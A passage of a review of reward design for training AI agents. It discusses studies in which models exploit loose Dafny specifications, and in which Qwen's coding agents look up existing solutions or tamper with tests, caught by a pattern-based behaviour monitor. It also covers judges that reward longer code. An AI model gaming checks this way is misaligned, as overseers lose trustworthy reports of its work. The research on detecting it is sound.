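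Egashira and colleagues describe a similar result from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which also compared checkers on mathematics problems. Model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but models trained against them exploited their errors and ended up worse. Most of the studies of tool use select a judge by its agreement with human labels, which may not show how well it will work as a training reward.

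For APIs, the comparison supports using programmed checks wherever the expected value can be fixed in advance, even if they reject some correct calls. It is less informative about free text such as titles and messages.

### How Qwen checks its coding tasks

Even an error-free checker can reward the wrong thing if the task description is weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software proves that a program meets a formal specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting loose specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained with feedback over several turns. The pass rate on the remaining benchmark rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

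Alibaba's Qwen Team ran into both problems, weak tasks and exploited tests, at a larger scale. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) judges rewards by their scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A reward is scalable if developers can produce it cheaply enough for training, faithful to the extent that it reflects the user's intent, and robust if its verdicts remain accurate on unusual attempts and while a model trains against it. According to the paper, unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the intent, model judges are scalable and faithful but open to exploitation, and human experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

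The team's main coding tasks come from changes that programmers made to public software projects. The model reads a description of the problem and edits the code, and the edit counts as correct if it passes tests based on the original change. Some descriptions depend on private discussions that the model can't see. Some tests check a different function from the one described, or require the edit to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code.

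To filter out such tasks, an agent explores each software environment, reads the tests and runs commands. It then decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The second question is harder. Measured against human labels, one version of the filter, which was given examples and the correct patch, scored 91% on clarity and 81% on matching tests. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

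Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same. The filter also showed that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it usually solved.

### What the behaviour monitor changed

Even when the tests match the instruction well, an agent can get the answer illegitimately. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked internet access where a task didn't need it, but some agents still looked for an existing solution instead of writing one. In one analysis, agents did this in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Attempts in which an agent tried to tamper with the tests passed less often than average.

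The team added a monitor that checks the commands, files and network requests in each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each period of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list.

| Average over three software benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
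| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two rows above it. The total pass rate fell by 7.7 points while the share of clean solutions rose by 20.3 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have kept the worse model. In its introduction, the Qwen Team credits the filter and the monitor together for these gains, but only the monitor changes in the table's comparison.

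The monitor also defines what counts as hacking, so a model that learned a shortcut missing from the list would raise the clean score. The Atlassian study has the same weakness. The baseline score may be too low, because an attempt that looked up a fix counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task alone. The change is large enough that the monitor probably helped, but independent reviewers would have to label a sample of attempts to measure how much.

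In a second experiment, on web pages, judges given only screenshots or code scored longer code higher, and the models trained with them wrote longer and longer code. The Qwen Team replaced these judges with one that examines recordings of a program clicking and typing on the finished page. Scores on test tasks improved, and the code stopped getting longer. Like a state check on an API, this reward depends largely on what the software does, and extra code alone cannot improve that.

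### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen Team conclude from these results that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so developers must keep changing the reward along with the model. Their data support only the narrower claim that one fixed reward stopped guiding one model toward clean solutions on tasks where shortcuts were available. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean solutions dropped sharply late in training.

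It is less clear whether the monitor had to keep changing. The team updated the monitor's patterns throughout the run, and the comparison has no run with a frozen list. If the first list had worked equally well to the end, a fixed reward would have remained effective. The experiments also follow models through training. Applying one reward to models of increasing ability would test the claim more directly.

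The rest of the team's case is an argument that every checker measures a stand-in for what the user wants, that users can't state all their wishes in advance, and that training rewards any behaviour that satisfies the stand-in, even when it isn't what the user wants. This is convincing for open-ended software projects. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial behaviour. A checker for one Jira request doesn't face that problem, because it only has to compare a finite set of records after a finite attempt.

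Zhang's results count somewhat against the general claim, since exploitation did not grow under a fixed and visibly weak reward. But those models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, while Qwen's agents had a full software environment to explore. Both results are compatible with the narrower claim that a fixed reward fails once the model can find an exploit that works often enough to be reinforced.

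A fixed set of tasks also stops being useful once the model solves all of them, even without exploiting the checker, because GRPO then has nothing left to learn from. The Qwen Team include this in their argument, but harder tasks would fix it without changing the checker.

Revising a checker doesn't always improve it. For long programming projects, the team revised an evaluating agent's instructions several times. The agent picked the best of several programs in 57.9% of cases with the first revised version and 67.4% with the fourth, but only 59.6% with the fifth, which added more detailed rules. Each revision therefore needs to be tested on attempts with known outcomes.

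### From code to API calls

An agent that can only call a service's endpoints has fewer shortcuts than one with a command line and internet access. It can't edit the tests or search the web for the answer if the developer keeps the checker and the references outside the environment. Its trace is also a list of named calls with arguments, which is easier to monitor than arbitrary commands.

The expected result is also often more precise. A Jira sub-task has one correct parent and one correct assignee, whereas a software problem can have many correct patches. A fixed checker that compares such values in the final state and rejects unintended changes could stay useful for much longer than Qwen's test suites did, but none of these experiments has tested this.

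The Gaia2 exploit showed that tasks ending in a written answer are closer to Qwen's situation. Developers need to check the rewards for these tasks regularly during training, using new attempts from the current model instead of the fixed set they used to approve the judge.

Qwen's task filter applies most directly to APIs. A task's reference calls can contradict its request, just as unit tests can, and the audits of τ-bench found many such cases. An agent could read each request, run the reference calls in a copy of the service and flag any value that the request doesn't support. The work would grow with the number of tasks, but a model would do most of it, and people would only have to examine the references it flags.
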